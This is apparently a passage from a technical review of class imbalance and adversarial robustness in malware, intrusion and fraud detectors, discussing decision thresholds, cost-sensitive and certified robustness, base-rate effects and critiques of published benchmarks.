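When the attacker can move both classes, a threshold of 0 minimises both clean and robust balanced error. When the attacker can move only one class, the two objectives conflict slightly, because robust balanced error is lowest at a threshold of −0.25, which raises clean balanced error from 15.9% to 16.6%. A developer who weights the classes equally but wrongly prepares for attacks on both would keep the threshold at 0, and balanced error under the one-sided attack would be only 0.7 points higher than at −0.25.

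Preparing for the wrong attack does more harm if the developer weights the classes by their priors. With $q$ for the log-odds of the majority class, the best threshold against a one-sided attack is

$$c=\frac{q}{2\mu-\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

For a 4:1 majority, this threshold is 0.67, close to the 0.69 that is best without an attacker. Standard adversarial training perturbs both classes, which moves the threshold to 1.39. At 1.39, 81% of disguised positives escape detection, compared with 57% at 0.67. Perturbing only the positive examples during training avoids this mistake.

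### Costs and guarantees for particular mistakes

A cost matrix can describe one-sided attacks and more complicated cases. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, let $C_{jk}$ be the harm done when an attacker turns an example of class $j$ into apparent class $k$. A malware developer could set the cost to 1 for malware that passes as benign and 0 for the reverse. Their training loss is

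$$\text{clean cross-entropy}+\alpha\sum_j\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne j}C_{jk}\,e^{-J_{ik}}\Big),$$

where $N_j$ is the number of examples in class $j$, and the outer sum covers the classes with at least one nonzero cost. $J_{ik}$ is a guaranteed lower bound on how far the true class's score stays ahead of class $k$'s under any allowed perturbation. The clean term counts every example equally, but the robust term averages within each class first. Class size therefore affects the first term and not the second.

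Zhang and Evans compared this loss with one that treats all changes of class as equally harmful. Their robust error counts every example that they cannot prove safe, so it is an upper bound on the true robust error, whereas error under PGD or AutoAttack is a lower bound. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, protecting only dogs lowered the robust error on dogs from 57.2% to 28.9% and the overall clean error from 31.8% to 30.7%.

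The gains were smaller when training had to protect against more kinds of error. On handwritten digits, protecting 4s from becoming 9s cut that error from 10.1% to 1.0%, but protecting all odd digits from becoming any other digit cut their error only from 14.5% to 10.0%. Both datasets are roughly balanced, and Zhang and Evans acknowledge that neither has an obvious cost matrix that is meaningful for security.

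Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, designed a network for problems with one "sensitive" class, such as malware. In the simplest version, its score $g(x)$ is a convex function of the input, and a positive score means "sensitive". A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so for any perturbation $\delta$

$$g(x+\delta)\;\ge\; g(x)-\|\nabla g(x)\|_*\,\|\delta\|,$$

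where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. No perturbation smaller than $g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|_*$ can make the score negative. Convexity gives no similar guarantee for the other class, which doesn't need one if nobody attacks it.

For malware stored as an image with one pixel per byte, an $\ell_1$ guarantee of size $r$ means that an attacker could rewrite any $r$ bytes without escaping detection. Computing the guarantee took about 3 milliseconds per file, compared with nearly two minutes for randomised smoothing, a common alternative. Pfrommer and colleagues consider this application mainly an illustration, because reordering unrelated instructions can change far more bytes without changing what a program does. Their classifier also distinguished one malware family from others, not malware from legitimate software.

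A detector that flags everything cannot be evaded, so robustness on the sensitive class means little without a false-alarm rate. To compare methods fairly, Pfrommer and colleagues set each threshold so that both classes had the same clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, this rule gives a threshold of 0, whereas minimising one-sided error gives −0.25.

The same caution applies to evasion rates, which measure missed malware but not false alarms on benign files, and so cover only half of the one-sided objective. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a detector against an attacker that adapts to it. Evasion fell to between 0% and 1.89% on three malware families, which is an impressive result on misses. Standard classifiers and simpler retraining often remained vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%.

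### Class ratios in security data

Balanced error can be a dangerous training objective for intrusion detection because intrusions are so rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records came from an intrusion. At that rate, balanced error counts one missed intrusion record as much as about 50,000 false alarms.

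Suppose one detector catches 70% of intrusion records with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which gives a balanced error of 15%. It raises about 10 false alarms a day, and 58% of its alarms are real. A second detector catches 99% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a balanced error of only 1%, but it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only 0.2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson argued that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system, which would then catch nothing. His figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds for any prior this low.

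Published datasets often have very different class ratios. *TESSERACT*, by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), argued that unrealistic ratios and careless mixing of old and new samples had inflated published results for Android malware, where F1 scores reached 0.99. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They estimated that about 10% of Android apps are malware, although it is the majority in some other settings, such as software download records.

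Kan and colleagues trained two detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, on apps from 2014 and tested them on later apps. Drebin is a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives F1 for malware.

| Detector | Malware in training data | F1, 10% malware in test data | F1, 90% malware in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Drebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
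| DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.84 |

Raising malware from 10% to 90% of the training data has the same effect, on average, as giving it 81 times the weight. For Drebin, this lowers F1 when the test set has a realistic share of malware and greatly raises it when the share is unrealistic. A researcher who used the unrealistic test set would therefore wrongly conclude that rebalancing helps. Kan and colleagues allow developers to tune the training ratio but insist on a realistic ratio in the test data.

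They varied the test ratio by randomly removing legitimate apps, which on average would have left balanced error unchanged.

Whether the test apps were newer than the training apps affected Drebin's performance more than the proportion of malware in training did. With 10% malware throughout, its F1 was 0.85 when training and test apps came from the same years and 0.47 when the test apps were newer. Malware can change over time, and legitimate software does too, so adjusting for class priors cannot correct for the difference.

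Intrusion datasets have similar problems. Real traffic is mostly benign, but the benchmarks range from mostly benign to mostly attacks. *BARS* (2026), a method for reducing false alarms, was tested in this field.

Weighting the classes equally can increase the influence of benign traffic in a dataset where most traffic is hostile, but would greatly reduce it in deployment, where most traffic is benign.

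Rebalancing increased false alarms in an experiment without an adversarial attack on the classifier. *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) tested SMOTE on a rare class of intrusions in which an outsider gains access to a local machine. Recall rose from 80.4% to 95.1%, but precision fell from 89.3% to 69.3%. For every 100 such intrusions, SMOTE caught about 15 more and added about 33 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each alarm costs to investigate.

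*Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) trained a neural network's features on class-balanced batches, then classified each new flow by comparing it with labelled examples. Keeping the natural class mix among those examples worked much better than balancing them. This resembles the earlier advice to learn the features and choose the threshold separately.

### Rebalanced detectors under attack

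In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) combined rebalancing with attacks on a dataset of 1.2 million network flows. They oversampled the smaller classes and used class weights. Only 27% of the flows are benign. The rarest of the 12 classes, ARP spoofing, has five or six examples, and UDP flooding has 791.

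Raj and colleagues' main neural network had a clean accuracy of 99.1%. Under PGD, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell to 85.4% at a budget of 0.01 and 28.7% at 0.1. A classifier that always predicted "port scan" would have scored 35.8%. They report that the rarest classes became undetectable under many of the attacks, and conclude that balanced training is not enough when data are extremely scarce.

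The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The test set contained only one ARP spoofing flow, and the network's F1 for this class on clean data was 0.041. The network must have detected that flow, because F1 is zero without a true positive, but the low score implies about 47 false alarms. The experiment also had no unbalanced network for comparison, and its attacks altered traffic statistics with no check that a real attacker could produce the altered values.

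In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) addressed that last problem with a realistic attack that repairs the record after every step, for example by recalculating a loan's instalment from its amount, interest rate and term. The attack also leaves unchanged any field that the attacker could not alter, such as a credit bureau's records. They measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random ranking scores roughly the share of positives. The table shows results for a neural network with class weights.

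| Data | Positives | Clean | Unrestricted attack | Realistic attack | Realistic attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payment fraud | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Simulated card fraud | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Loan defaults | 20% | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |

The unrestricted attack defeats all three detectors, but the realistic one does little damage on online payments, where the attacker cannot change many of the useful features. On loans, the borrower controls enough of these features to push detection performance well below that of a random ranking. Robustness in these applications thus depends heavily on which features the attacker can change, which an image benchmark with the same perturbation budget for every pixel cannot measure.

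Adversarial training helped on three datasets but not on a fourth, which contains real card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. The result on the fourth is very noisy because Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten fraudulent payments in each test set.

*FraudBench* does not show whether class weights help, because every neural network in it used them. PR-AUC, like AUC, cannot measure the effect of moving a threshold. The published attack procedure is not limited to fraudulent records, so the results may differ from those under a one-sided attack.

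*Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that adding artificial examples of rare attacks to the training data improved both class balance and robustness. However, the same kind of generator produced both these examples and the test attacks. A detector could do well on this test by learning to recognise the generator's output and still fail against an attacker who uses another method.

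No published study appears to compare ordinary and balanced training under realistic one-sided attacks and report the errors for each class. For fraud, malware and intrusions, the support for balancing under attack therefore comes mostly from theory and from experiments with images.

### Attackers who choose their class

Class priors describe past data, but attackers can change them. Let $a_c$ be the share of attacks that are of type $c$, and $r_c$ the detector's miss rate on that type under attack. The share of attacks that succeed is

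$$\sum_c a_c\,r_c .$$

If attackers spread themselves evenly over the attack types, the share of attacks missed is the average of the per-type miss rates $r_c$, which a balanced objective minimises. If they can all switch to the type that is missed most often, the share missed rises to the largest $r_c$.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of each of two types of fraud and 70% of a third, for an average miss rate of 30%. Another detector misses 35% of each type, so its average is worse. But once fraudsters discover that the first detector is weak on the third type and switch to it, 70% of their attempts succeed, compared with 35% against the second detector. Worst-class training, which minimizes the highest miss rate, is therefore better against attackers who can switch freely between types. If some types of fraud are more profitable than others, the developer should weight each type's miss rate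 by the loss from a missed fraud of that type before taking the maximum.

Most attackers are less flexible than this. Someone with stolen card numbers may not know how to run a loan scam, and attackers need time to discover which attacks get through. The best objective then lies between the average and the maximum, and choosing it requires data on how quickly attackers switch between attacks.

Raj and colleagues tried to simulate such a change by making three attack classes ten times as common in the test data. Copying test examples changes the shares $a_c$ but leaves every miss rate $r_c$ unchanged, so a developer could calculate the result from the original error rates. The simulation does not capture attackers who move to a class because the detector is weak there.

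Attackers can also change the total number of attacks. If intrusions became ten times as common in Axelsson's example, the share of the first detector's alarms that are real would rise from 58% to 93%, with no change in its balanced error. A developer who can measure the new attack rate can apply the correction for a known prior described earlier, without retraining.

The true share of fraud is difficult to measure because successful attacks often go unrecorded. If fraudsters find a disguise that works, their payments may enter the next training set labelled as legitimate. The recorded share of fraud then falls while the true share rises. A detector trained for plain accuracy on those records would flag even fewer payments, which would make the disguise more effective.
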